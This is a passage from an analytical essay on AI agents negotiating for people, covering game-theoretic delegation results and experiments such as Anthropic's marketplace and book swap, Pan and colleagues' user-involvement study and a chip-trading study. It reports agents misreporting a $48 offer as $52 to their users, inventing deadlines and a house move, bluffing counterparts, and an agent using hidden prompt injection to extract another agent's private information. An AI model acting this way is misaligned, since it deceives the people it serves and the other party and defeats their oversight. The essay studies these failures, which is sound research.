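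Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, argues that contracts outsiders can't see don't change a game's Nash equilibrium outcomes if two conditions hold. Everyone must know that some contract solves the ordinary problems between principal and agent, such as getting the agent to make an effort, and the principal and agent must have the same preferences over income and effort. He expects that these conditions usually fail. When they do, terms that the principal included only to share risk or encourage effort may also commit the agent in its dealings with others.

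Hiring a delegate can sometimes change the other side's behavior even if they see only that the delegate exists. *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) gives an example in which a proposer offers a responder one of two splits, $5 for the proposer and $1 for the responder, or the reverse. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder playing in person will accept $1, so the proposer offers $1. If the responder visibly hires a delegate whose pay depends on refusing the low offer and accepting the high one, the proposer has to offer $5.

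Now suppose the proposer can see that the responder has hired a delegate but not what the contract contains. The proposer should offer $5 if the chance of facing a tough delegate is above 4/5. Koçkesen and Ok argue that a sensible proposer will believe the chance is that high, because nobody would pay for a delegate who accepts the same $1 they would have accepted themselves. The argument assumes that hiring a delegate costs money and serves no other purpose. It is much weaker for AI assistants, because people use them to save time, and the most likely reason for Tom to send one to negotiate is that he is busy.

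Some goals of AI delegates are easier for the other side to observe than others. Fershtman and Judd thought managers would learn each other's incentives through repeated dealings, because firms rarely change their contracts. People may learn the habits of widely sold AI models in a similar way, since many people can observe them. A user's private instruction is much harder to check, and the other side has no more reason to believe a user who announces one than someone who announces a price limit. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) considers restrictions that the developer builds in. If the other side can see which AI a user has chosen, and that AI cannot cheat, the user doesn't have to convince anyone of her own good intentions. But the paper assumes as a benchmark that the choice is observable, and in practice somebody would have to make it observable.

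Tom could also protect himself by ordering his agent to bring exactly 10 crates whatever happens. Maya's instruction then can't change how many crates Tom's agent brings, and the best she can do is bring 10 as well. Fershtman and Judd accept that such orders would restore the ordinary outcome if owners knew the market in advance. Owners usually don't, and a fixed order prevents the delegate from responding to what it finds, which is a main reason for having a delegate.

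### Visible instructions and cooperation

If rivals can see instructions, owners can also use them to cooperate. Suppose each cider maker instructs their agent: "Bring 7.5 crates if the other agent has this same instruction, and otherwise bring 10." If both do this, each earns £112.50. An owner who gives any other instruction faces 10 crates from the rival and can earn at most £100, so neither gains by changing their instruction alone.

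Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991), in *Observable Contracts*, prove the stronger result that when everyone knows the contracts, every Pareto optimal outcome of a game can become the unique subgame perfect equilibrium of the game in which players choose contracts for their delegates. (A *subgame perfect* equilibrium doesn't rely on threats nobody would carry out.) *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate* finds that owners who can revise their contracts before these become common knowledge can coordinate on any outcome that pays them at least as much as ordinary strategic delegation. For Maya and Tom, that means anything from £72 to £112.50 each. At the top of this range, the customers would be worse off than with faithful agents, so from their point of view the owners' cooperation is again collusion.

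These results show that good outcomes are possible, but the parties still have to agree on one. For the cider makers, 7.5 crates each is an obvious choice. In other games, the parties disagree about what would happen without an agreement, so no proposal looks like an improvement to both.

### Improving the game without predicting it

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) propose a way around this disagreement. They imagine two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want the oil-rich desert between them. Each appoints a delegate who can demand the desert or refrain, and can do either with an army or with only the country's leader. The table lists Aliceland's payoff first.

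| Aliceland's choice | Bobbesia demands, army | Bobbesia refrains, army | Bobbesia demands, leader only | Bobbesia refrains, leader only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demands, army | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Refrains, army | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Demands, leader only | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Refrains, leader only | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each country is better off with an army whatever the other does, because an armed country can invade an unarmed one. So both delegates arm and play the game in the top left corner. It has one equilibrium in which Aliceland gets the desert, another in which Bobbesia does, and a third in which each delegate demands it with probability 1/4. Even excellent strategists may fail to settle on the same equilibrium, and the result may be a war, with a payoff of −3 for each country.

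A simple remedy would be to toss a coin for the desert. The toss is worth 1 to each country on average. But Aliceland will refuse if it expects Bobbesia to back down, since it then expects to get 2 without the toss. Bobbesia may refuse for the same reason.

Instead, the countries tell their delegates to leave the armies at home, to choose only between demanding and refraining, and to treat a clash between two unarmed demands as being as bad as war. The delegates face the same strategic problem as before, but the worst result is harmless to the countries.

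| If the armed delegates would have chosen | Worth to the countries | The unarmed delegates choose | Payoffs in their instructions | Worth to the countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | Both demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both refrain | 1, 1 | Both refrain | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

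Neither country does worse in any row, and both do better in the first. Oesterheld and Conitzer call such a change a *safe Pareto improvement* because every principal is certain to do at least as well as under the default, and nobody has to estimate how the delegates would have played. If the delegates did use the equilibrium with probability 1/4, they would clash one time in sixteen, and the change would raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. The argument doesn't depend on that probability, so a country that expects to win the desert can accept the change too.

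The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- The instructions are public and binding, and each applies only if the other country gives a matching one. If Aliceland disarmed alone, Bobbesia could keep its army and gain 5 while Aliceland lost 5.
- Delegates never choose an action that another action always beats, and removing such actions doesn't change how they play. This is why we can ignore the unarmed options in the original game.
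- Delegates play two games in corresponding ways if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the units of the payoffs.
- Delegates can't make further binding commitments or appoint delegates of their own.

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that giving delegates goals that differ from their principals' can be an equilibrium when the principals choose programs that read each other, as long as the default outcome gives each principal at least what it could guarantee itself.

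Of the assumptions, language-model delegates seem most likely to break the one about corresponding games. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention the objection that people use labels and context to coordinate, and reply that any context that matters should count as part of the game. But language models respond to labels, as Hayler and colleagues saw when some models picked the lever with the red arrow. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) notes that earlier work found that framing affects how the models play. Suppose Aliceland's delegate would have won the desert in the original game, but Bobbesia's delegate, knowing that nobody has an army, now demands it too. Aliceland then gets 1 instead of 2, so the improvement wasn't safe. Testers could check for this by giving the same delegates both versions of a game many times, though a difference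 in how often they clash would show only that the assumption fails, not who would have won a particular dispute.

Sometimes one principal can make the change alone. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, two robots share a resource and must each choose between two projects. Robot 1 gains by stealing the resource whatever Robot 2 does, so Robot 2 guards it closely, which slows both of them down. Robot 1's owner commits it not to steal and adjusts its payoffs to keep the robots' disagreement about projects the same. Robot 2 can then stop guarding, and both owners gain whichever projects the robots choose. If both robots work on Project 1, for example, the owners get 3 and 5 instead of 2 and 4.

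### Later extensions

Many games have no harmless substitute for conflict. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) lets the players create one. Its example is a version of Chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and each can dare or swerve. If both dare, they crash and each gets −9. If only one dares, that driver gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both swerve, each gets 3. The second driver can also concede, but no sensible driver would, because this gives the first driver 8 and the second 0.

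The drivers agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on paper instead, and bind themselves to act on the result. If only the first driver writes "dare", the second concedes and the first hands over 3, so they get 5 and 3 instead of 5 and 1. If both write "dare", they enter a lottery with a 5/12 chance of a crash, which is worth −2 to each instead of −9. If both write "swerve", each gets 4 instead of 3. Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the contest on paper is strategically the same as the one on the road, and neither driver does worse.

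This requires payments between the players as well as binding promises. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also consider players who can only destroy some of their own payoff, which surprisingly makes some new improvements possible. They also consider players who sell an outsider a financial contract tied to the contents of the papers. They show that with such outsiders, a safe improvement exists under mild assumptions in essentially every game that isn't constant-sum. In random games, their methods found improvements much more often than earlier methods did, and payments helped most. These results are calculations about games, and no AI delegates played them.

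Other extensions reduce what the principals must be able to inspect. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), Sauerberg and Oesterheld study promises whose breach anyone can detect by watching the game, such as a promise not to use certain actions. Without reading any instructions, the two countries could rely on each other's promise to leave the armies at home, although the changed payoff for a clash would stay hidden. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), the delegates are programs that keep their usual demands and renegotiate if the result is wasteful. Each program moves to a better outcome if the other does the same. This resembles the fallback Clifton suggested adding to binding promises.

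### The choice of delegates

Under faithful delegation, the clash between delegates has the same form as the clash between their principals. Under strategic delegation it may not, and there is a further interaction in which the principals choose what goals to give their delegates. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, call this a "meta-game" between users. They study learning programs that play repeatedly for their users, as in online auctions, and find that users generally have reason to misreport their own parameters to their programs. Such misreports, like Maya's false cost, can lead to very different outcomes from those a standard analysis predicts.

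A label based only on how the delegates deal with each other can then be wrong in either direction. When the unarmed delegates both demand the desert, they get −3 each and are in conflict, but their countries get 1 each, which is on the countries' frontier. Over the four outcomes the delegates can reach, each has an individual alignment of only about 0.44. This is lower than that of the assistant that betrayed Tom over the desk, even though the difference between the delegates' goals and their countries' is meant to protect the countries.

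The delegate hired to refuse $1 is the opposite case. The proposer offers $5, the delegate accepts, and an observer sees a friendly two-message exchange. The proposer and responder did compete over the money, but the contest ended when the responder hired the delegate. Choosing an off-the-shelf model can have the same effect without any special instruction, since *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* reports that models from different companies differ in how much they cooperate.

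To find out whether a principal gave a delegate different goals by mistake or strategically, one can ask whether the principal would correct the delegate even if the other side did not correct theirs, and whether the principal would do so if the other side did too.

| Principal | Correct their own delegate alone? | Correct both delegates together? |
|---|---|---|
| Tom, whose assistant paid £99 for the desk | Yes | Yes, though Maya's needs no correction |
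| A cider maker competing on quantity | No, profit falls from £72 to £64 | Yes, profit rises from £72 to £100 |
| A cider maker competing on price | No, profit falls from £252 to about £251 | No, profit falls to £242 |
| Aliceland, with its delegate unarmed | No, Bobbesia's delegate would bring its army | Not if it expects to win the desert |

The cider makers who compete on quantity need an agreement to give both agents their owners' goals, because a maker who did this alone would be worse off. Those who compete on price would refuse to make the change even together, so any pressure to do it would have to come from their customers or a regulator.

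## What experiments show about delegates that act for people

We knew the payoffs of the cider makers and the two countries, so we could always say how far a delegate's goal was from its principal's. Someone has to find out what real people want. Researchers who test delegates on real people therefore have to measure both how well each delegate represented its person and how well the delegates dealt with each other.

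### A marketplace run by Claude

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded second-hand goods for a week on behalf of 69 of the company's San Francisco employees. Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to behave. The answers became the agent's instructions. Each employee had $100 to spend. The agents then posted items, haggled and closed deals in a Slack channel, and no human stepped in until the goods were handed over.

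The agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, across more than 500 listed items. Each person averaged between five and six deals, counting both purchases and sales. The agents had no fixed procedure for making offers, so they had to find partners and settle terms in ordinary language. They were clearly able to make deals with each other, but it is hard to judge whether 186 is a high number without an estimate of how many worthwhile deals were possible.

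How well the agents represented people is less clear. One employee asked for an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and the agent described wiping away a tear over a folding bicycle. Another employee's agent judged his taste well but didn't know he already owned the snowboard it bought him, so the purchase was nearly worthless to him. A third agent excused a late reply by inventing a recent house move. Anthropic suspects that this agent had slipped into playing a human.

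Anthropic also compared two models without telling the participants, by running four copies of the market in parallel. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Only one market, an all-Opus one, led to real exchanges, and participants didn't learn which it was until they had completed a survey.

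Opus agents got better prices than Haiku agents. An Opus agent sold a lab-grown ruby for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same ruby for $35. For 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed market and Haiku sold in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average. Across all 782 deals in the four markets, an Opus agent sold the same item for an estimated $2.68 more than a Haiku agent did and bought it for an estimated $2.45 less. Adding the two effects gives an expected price for each pairing of seller and buyer, relative to a sale between two Haiku agents.

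| Seller's agent | Buyer's agent | Expected price difference |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku | Haiku | $0 |
| Opus | Opus | +$0.23 |
| Opus | Haiku | +$2.68 |
| Haiku | Opus | −$2.45 |

Pairs of equally strong agents settle on nearly the same price, whichever model they run on. But the same item costs $5.13 more when an Opus agent sells it to a Haiku agent than when a Haiku agent sells it to an Opus agent. That gap is large for a market where the average price is $20.05 and the median is $12.

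Every dollar that the stronger model won came from the person on the other side, as with the price of Maya's desk, so this isn't conflict. On this evidence, it isn't a sell-out either, because the Haiku agents worked from the same interviews as the Opus agents and seem simply to have been weaker bargainers.

The estimate covers only completed deals, and Anthropic acknowledges that it could overstate the effect if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities. Opus agents also closed about two more deals per person than Haiku agents did. However, the real market, where every agent ran on Opus, produced 186 deals, compared with an average of about 199 in the other three, so there is no sign that stronger agents increased the total amount of trade. Some of the Opus agents' extra deals may have come at the expense of people with Haiku agents.

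Asking for a tough negotiator made little difference. One participant told Claude to "negotiate hard and lowball at first", while another wanted to seem nice to colleagues. Items from sellers who had asked for aggressive bargaining sold for about $6 more, but those sellers had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After Anthropic adjusted for asking price, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Buyers who asked for aggressive bargaining didn't pay less, and sellers who did so weren't significantly more likely to sell. Participants chose their own instructions, so this comparison is weaker than the randomised one between models, and with 69 people it could easily miss a small effect. Still, within the limits people set, the price seems to have depended more on which model they got than on how hard they asked it to bargain.

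People also care about things other than price. The participant who wanted to seem nice may well have preferred a friendly sale at $30 to a hard-won one at $36. In that case, an agent that got the extra $6 would have represented that person worse, although it would look more successful if judged by price alone.

People with Haiku, the weaker model, didn't seem to notice. Participants rated the fairness of deals on a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Participants were slightly more satisfied with Opus, but not significantly so. Twenty-eight people had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other. When they ranked what they had bought and sold in each, 17 ranked their Opus market higher and 11 their Haiku market.

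Some people may still have been able to tell the difference. At least 20 of the 28 people would have had to agree for Anthropic's test to find a significant result. Seventeen (61%) preferred their Opus results. If that were the rate among people in general, a sample this small would miss the preference about five times in six. The fairness scale could also hide complaints, since a deal that was unfair to the seller and one that was unfair to the buyer can average out to 4. And people were ranking whole collections of purchases and sales, in which getting the right bicycle may matter more than saving $3.

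However, the survey showed participants the results of all four markets, so they could see what else their items might have fetched. Someone who uses a commercial agent sees only one result, and would find it even harder to discover that a stronger agent could have done better. The participants were also volunteers from Anthropic, which makes the agents, and they were trading cheap goods with colleagues, so it's not surprising that most were happy with the experience and that 46% said they would pay for such a service.

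### Swapping books

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel, measured how well the agents knew the people they represented. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked with Claude for five minutes about what they liked to read. Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place, mais qui fixe les règles*, an article on a French technology news site, reports 201 participants. Their agents then pitched, haggled and swapped on an open trading floor, aiming for everyone to take home a book they enjoyed.

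Each person also ranked ten books, and their agent's ranking matched theirs on 61% of pairs. Ten books make 45 pairs, so the average agent ordered about 27 pairs correctly, compared with 22 or 23 by guessing. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, which seems fair, though a strictly faithful delegate would match on every pair.

Mistakes of this size can spoil a swap that looks good to both agents. Suppose Maya's assistant thinks she would prefer Tom's book to her own, and Tom's assistant thinks he would prefer Maya's. They swap, and both assistants count it as a gain. If each is right about its person 61% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, the swaps turn out like this:

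| Maya's assistant | Tom's assistant | How often | Result for Maya and Tom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 37% | Both gain |
| Right | Wrong | 24% | Maya gains, Tom loses |
| Wrong | Right | 24% | Tom gains, Maya loses |
| Wrong | Wrong | 15% | Both lose |

More than three in five swaps would leave at least one person with a book they liked less than the one they gave away. Real swaps probably go better, because an assistant is more likely to be right about two books when its person feels very differently about them, and those are also the books most worth swapping.

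The experiment's results fit this picture. According to Anthropic, the agents traded well, and the market fell short mostly because they lacked information about the people they represented. The agents did well in the agent game, but that game only roughly matched the principal game. A longer interview would help, and so would asking Tom whether he wants Maya's book before swapping. Better bargaining would help much less, because Maya's assistant can't correct what Tom's assistant believes about Tom.

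Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again found that the model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. Clubic reports that half the agents were told to be ruthless, while the other half were also told to make sure that everyone left with a book. The cooperative agents accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often, so the instructions did change their behavior. But by Clubic's figures, ruthless agents scored only 0.02 points more than cooperative ones, while agents running on Opus scored 0.12 points more than those running on Haiku.

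Clubic adds that this score was based on Claude's own ranking of the books. If so, the 0.12 points measure how much better Opus was at getting the books that the agent thought its person wanted. The person's own gain could be much smaller, since the agent's ranking was wrong on about two pairs in five. A stronger model might also conduct a better interview, but the trading score wouldn't show that.

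### When the user stays involved

The agents in the San Francisco market couldn't ask their users anything once trading had begun. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu et al., 2026) tests what changes when an agent can. Two agents negotiate, and each has a user with private preferences that determine what every possible deal is worth. In the basic version, both users are absent and each agent gets a written description of its user's preferences. In the other version, one agent's user is present. That agent can consult its user privately before and during the negotiation, and it needs the user's consent before a deal is final. It doesn't get the description, so it has to ask the user about their preferences.

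Pan and colleagues ran each combination of seven negotiation games and eight models 100 times per version, for a total of 11,200 runs. Both agents in each negotiation ran on the same model, and another language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, played the user. The side with a user earned 13.7% more on average than it did without one, but the effect varied a lot between games.

| Game | What the two sides negotiate | Change in payout for the side with a user |
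|---|---|---|
| Buy-Sell | The price of one item | +35.8% |
| Ultimatum | How to split $100 | +25.9% |
| Service Contract | An engineer's hourly rate and length of contract | +19.2% |
| Bike Sale | The price of a bicycle | +12.4% |
| Car Sale | The price of a used car | +1.4% |
| CaSiNo | Who gets how much food, water and firewood | +1.0% (not significant) |
| Deal or No Deal | Who gets which books, hats and balls | −0.7% (not significant) |

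In the last two games, the parties value several kinds of item differently, so both can gain from a trade, and having a user made no significant difference. The largest gains came in games about a single price or sum, where one side's gain usually comes out of the other's share. If two agents would otherwise have split the $100 equally, a 25.9% increase would give one about $63 and leave the other about $37. Having a user therefore seems to help an agent claim a larger share more than it helps both sides find a better deal, though some of the gain could also come from fewer failed negotiations, because both sides get nothing without a deal. The advantage might largely cancel out if both sides had a user, but Pan and colleagues did not test this.

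The gain came from what the user said. When a passive user answered every question with a stock phrase such as "I'll leave it to you", there was no gain (−0.3%). When the user took part in the opening conversation and then became passive, the gain was 7.0%, about half the full effect. The gain also varied by model. Claude Haiku 4.5 earned 19.0% more with a user, while the newer Claude Sonnet 5 earned only 1.7% more, a difference that was not statistically significant.

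The presence of a user also made the agents less honest. Misconduct towards the other side, such as threatening to turn to other buyers who didn't exist, roughly doubled. In 14.3% of games, agents behaved badly towards their own users. One told its user that the other side had offered $52 when the offer was $48. Another said that it would close the deal unless the user objected within two minutes, although the game had no time limit. Misconduct didn't correlate with payouts, so it wasn't an effective way of serving the user. It also appeared with passive users, who contributed nothing to the bargaining.

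This weakens the earlier suggestion that an assistant can avoid trouble by asking its principal before doing anything irreversible. The agents in this experiment had to ask, but users saw only what their own agent told them, not the messages between the agents. A user who wrongly believes the offer is $52 is consenting to a deal that nobody has proposed. Such misreporting is a control failure even if the price is good, and a study that recorded only prices would not detect it.

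The experiment can't show how real users would react, since they may ask more questions than a simulated user or approve things without reading them. Another limitation is that a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judged what counted as misconduct. But both versions of each game had the same preferences and possible deals, so the difference in behaviour is hard to explain by anything except the user's involvement.

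### Advice, feedback or full delegation

In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 243 people. Each person played three games in a group of three, trading chips of different colours. The researchers randomly assigned each player a private value for each colour. On every turn, one player proposed a trade, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two decided privately whether to accept. Participants received $10 plus a bonus that depended on their gains and averaged $4.50.

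Each game offered a different kind of AI help, and players could ignore it on any turn:

- An *adviser* recommended a move, which the player could accept, change or reject.
- A *coach* commented on a move that the player had drafted.
- A *delegate* made the move itself, and the player couldn't veto it.

All three ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025. Because the researchers set the value of the chips, the AI didn't have to guess at anybody's tastes. This almost removes the problem that held back the book swap, so the results mainly show how well the players and their AI systems dealt with each other.

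Zhu and colleagues measured each group's gain as a share of the largest gain possible. Groups of people without AI had reached 0.537 in an earlier study with the same game, and simulated groups of only AI agents reached 0.595. Access to the delegate raised a group's result by 0.084 over the groups without AI, compared with 0.026 for the coach and 0.006 for the adviser. The delegate's effect was statistically significant before the researchers corrected for making three comparisons (p = 0.033) but not afterwards (p = 0.10), although the paper's summary describes it as significant. The advantage is therefore promising but not yet established.

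When the researchers asked participants which kind of help they would choose in future, 44% picked the adviser, 19% the delegate and 15% the coach, and 21% wanted none. In the games that offered a delegate, about a third of players never let it propose a trade.

Zhu and colleagues explain the mismatch by what they call a human filter. When players had an adviser, accepted trades that came from its suggestions produced an average joint gain of 3.20, compared with 2.68 for trades that players proposed by themselves. A delegate's proposals reached the other players unchanged, but players with an adviser often changed or ignored its suggestions and returned to cautious trades, such as one chip for one chip, which look fair but leave some of the possible gain unused.

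The trades that players proposed by themselves were also better when a delegate was available, at 3.11. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a spillover, in which the delegates' good offers improved the market for everyone. They estimate that unassisted players on the other side of the trade gained 21.6% more, which is encouraging given the risk that delegates would exploit them. But players chose when to delegate, and if they delegated the difficult turns and kept the ones where they could already see a good trade, their own trades would look better without any spillover.

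Time pressure may also have helped the delegate. Players had 60 seconds to propose a trade, and the AI took more than ten seconds to respond. People using the adviser or the coach then had to read the response and decide what to do in the time left, while the delegate made the move itself. Zhu and colleagues say the time pressure pushed people towards quick moves of their own. An adviser might do much better in a negotiation by email, where people have days to reply.

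It is also unclear whether filtering was a mistake from the players' point of view. The game paid them only for increasing the value of their chips, but players who preferred equal-looking trades may have got what they wanted. Asking players to rank finished trades, as the book swappers ranked their books, would show whether they gave up money for fairness or missed the better deal.

The chip game tests how well players find good trades rather than whether they resist temptation, because nobody has to hand over chips and hope for something in return. Comparing people who play a social dilemma themselves with people who delegate it would be more relevant to the exchange in which Maya might post the bicycle and never get paid. Zhu and colleagues cite a study by Domingos and colleagues (2021), which found that delegating to agents can increase cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas. In these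 games, each member of a group is tempted to let the others contribute towards a shared target, but everyone may lose if the group misses it. So delegation doesn't always make people's dealings more selfish, though the study predates today's language-model agents.

### Unfriendly agents and larger sums

These experiments differ in where they got people's wishes from, but they are alike in some ways that limit what follows from them.

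| Experiment | Source of people's wishes | Who was on the other side | What a person could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, marketplace | Interview of under ten minutes | Claude agents acting for colleagues | Second-hand goods, median price $12 |
| Anthropic, book swap | Five-minute chat | Claude agents acting for colleagues | One book |
| Pan and colleagues | Preferences that researchers gave to simulated users | An agent running on the same model | Nothing |
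| Zhu and colleagues | Chip values that researchers assigned | Other participants, with access to the same AI | A bonus averaging $4.50 |

In these experiments, both sides' AI systems always came from the same company. Copies of one model may understand each other more easily than agents from rival companies do, as Hayler and colleagues saw when they paired different models in their signalling game. An agent that bargains with its own copy also faces an opponent with the same habits and weaknesses. The prices in the marketplace are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if Maya's assistant ran on Claude and Tom's on GPT.

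The agents also had little reason to attack each other. Clubic describes a competition at MIT, for which Michelle Vaccaro, now at Harvard Business School, analysed more than 180,000 negotiations between agents over things like job contracts and leases. One of the most effective agents hid instructions in its messages that led the other side's agent to reveal private information, a technique known as *prompt injection*. The second agent had stopped working for its own principal, though an onlooker might take the exchange for smooth cooperation because one agent asked and the other answered.

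Telling an agent to be ruthless did little in Anthropic's markets, but the competition suggests that a competitor who designs a whole strategy, including hidden instructions, can change the result a great deal. Anthropic notes a tension between its finding and that of Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that agents' performance depends on how people prompt them and even on those people's demographic characteristics. It also cites Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), who reached conclusions similar to its own about how model size affects negotiating ability. The safest reading is that a stronger model gives an agent an advantage, while simply asking it to bargain hard helps little.

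If so, bargaining results may come to depend on what people can pay for an agent. Clubic reports that personal agents already negotiate bills with customer-service departments in the United States, and that OpenAI offers its personal agents, called dots, only to subscribers on certain paid plans. Vaccaro thinks agents could help people who never had the time or money to hire a negotiator, but warns that the best agents could strengthen existing advantages if richer people get them first. Anthropic's price gaps are a reason to take the warning seriously. But the gap for sellers was about 13% of the average price of some cheap second-hand goods, and that percentage may not apply to a salary or a house, where people usually compare offers and take advice.

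Clubic also reports, citing the Financial Times, that Anthropic has been consulting law firms about how lawyers defend a client without crushing the other side. According to the report, the company wants to know when an agent should consult its user during a negotiation, and how suspicious it should be of the other side's AI. Pan and colleagues' findings suggest that these questions are linked, because agents that consulted a user bargained harder and were less honest with the other side.

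Companies have begun to try delegates on larger deals. The Business Times' *AI agents in bond market arrive with a stealthy Microsoft trade* describes how agents for Microsoft and the bank BNY negotiated a sale of US government bonds. Microsoft's treasury department gave its agent the limits of an acceptable deal, and the agents haggled within them. BNY's system restricted what the agents could do and let both sides confirm that they understood the proposed terms the same way. People then approved the trade.

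Confirming the terms protects against the false report of a $52 offer, since both sides check the same proposal. It doesn't show whether an agent got a good price within its boundaries, and neither does the polite tone of the transcript. Tom's £99 desk was also within his limit. With government bonds, the person approving the trade can look up what similar ones are selling for more easily than with second-hand desks or broken bicycles.

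## Whether to classify by the agents, by the principals or by both

Classifying an interaction between agents requires deciding whose goals count: the agents', the principals' or both. People who approve a deal between their agents, as Microsoft and BNY did with their bond sale, can compare its price with other prices without making that decision. Several recent classifications don't specify whose goals to use, and those that do differ on the answer.

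### Whose goals the taxonomies mean

Hammond and colleagues classify failures by the agents' objectives and by whether we want the agents to cooperate, so the two assistants that haggled for days over a Thursday meeting were in conflict, because one preferred 15:00 and the other 10:00. But when Hammond and colleagues introduce the scheme, they write that in most systems we want agents to work together to achieve "their respective goals or the goals of those who deployed them". Maya and Tom, who deployed the assistants, both wanted 10:00, so if we go by their goals, the failure to book the meeting was miscoordination.

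The "or" causes no problem as long as every agent is faithful to its principal, and Hammond and colleagues mostly write as if that were so. They leave the alignment of individual systems out of scope because that problem also arises with a single agent, and they expect agents that are well aligned with their users to cooperate and compete much as people do. But the difference between agents' goals and people's wishes matters for collusion, which in their scheme includes agents willingly cooperating on something people don't want. Applying that label requires knowing both the agents' goals and the wishes of some "we", who could be the deployers, a regulator or the public.

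Later work that uses the same vocabulary is split on this question. The passage on conflict in *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) closely follows Hammond and colleagues, but where they write that agents' objectives are rarely identical or completely opposed, it says this of human objectives. It infers that agents even moderately aligned with their owners will inherit the pattern, so that conflict starts with the principals and passes to their agents.

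*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that different organisations deploy, also starts with the principals. It defines strategic failures as those that arise when agents act for principals with divergent interests. Maya's and Tom's interests didn't diverge, so by this definition their empty calendar was not a strategic failure, even though their assistants argued stubbornly.

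Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues classify interactions by the agents. In the theoretical companion to their market experiment, they call miscoordination a "proper failure", in which agents don't reach their own objectives, and they think technical standards can reduce it. They expect conflict and collusion from agents that maximise their own payoffs. Yet elsewhere in the paper, they use miscoordination to mean that locally rational behaviour produces a globally harmful outcome. That describes overfishing, which Hammond and colleagues call conflict.

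*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) classifies by the agents' conduct and doesn't mention either side's principals. It defines collusion as coordination to get around safety constraints that apply to each agent individually. By this definition, four pricing agents that keep prices high would not be colluding unless someone had given them a constraint to get around.

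The broadest survey, *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), doesn't settle the matter either. It collected 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks, and only 7% of those frameworks covered multi-agent risks. Its category for multi-agent risks traces conflict and collusion to "incentives" without specifying whose. A separate category covers AI systems that act against human goals, especially those of designers or users. Tom's £99 desk could go in either category. The repository also classifies risks by whether a human or an AI system made the decision that caused them, but this doesn't help us choose, because the assistants caused the empty calendar whichever label we give it.

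Slattery and colleagues warn against using one name for different risks, and people now use "conflict" that way. Whether the label should refer to the agents, the principals or both depends on what people need it for.

### The case for classifying by the agents

The argument for using the agents' goals has three premises:

1. A label should help people predict what the delegates will do and choose a repair.
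2. Delegates act on their own goals, whatever their principals want.
3. Testers can discover those goals by experimenting on the delegates, while principals may be absent or unsure of their wishes.

The two cars on the Autobahn support the second premise. Someone who knew only the passengers' payoffs would have wrongly predicted that one car would take the beachfront road.

Knowing the agents' payoffs can also be enough to design a repair, even without knowing anything about the principals. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues propose penalties larger than anything an agent could gain by breaking a rule. In the exchange where neither assistant delivered, an assistant gained 0.01 by withholding, whatever the other did. A fine of 0.02 for withholding would make delivery the better choice either way, and Maya and Tom would get 0.99 each.

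This works because those assistants were faithful. Suppose somebody fined the haggling assistants for leaving the calendar empty, and they settled on 15:00. Both times are on the assistants' Pareto frontier, so this would end the assistants' conflict, but Maya and Tom would each get 6 instead of 10.

The third premise is the weakest. A language model has no readable table of payoffs, so researchers often take its goal from its instructions. Yadav and colleagues told every agent in their game to maximise the group's revenue. Going by those instructions, o3 and its copies shared a goal and their poor result was miscoordination, but o3 treated information as a bargaining chip in its notes, which makes the result look closer to conflict. The second reading led to a better fix, since a small payment for sharing nearly tripled o3's output.

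Defenders can reply that testers should infer goals from choices. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite research in which language models chose between many pairs of outcomes, and larger models had more coherent preferences. But the same choices can fit several goals. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also describe an experiment in which agents were trained on a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agents seemed to want the coin, but when the experimenters moved it, they ignored it and still ran to the right-hand end. Testers therefore need to check an inferred goal in situations unlike the ones they inferred it from, or the label only describes what the agent has already done.

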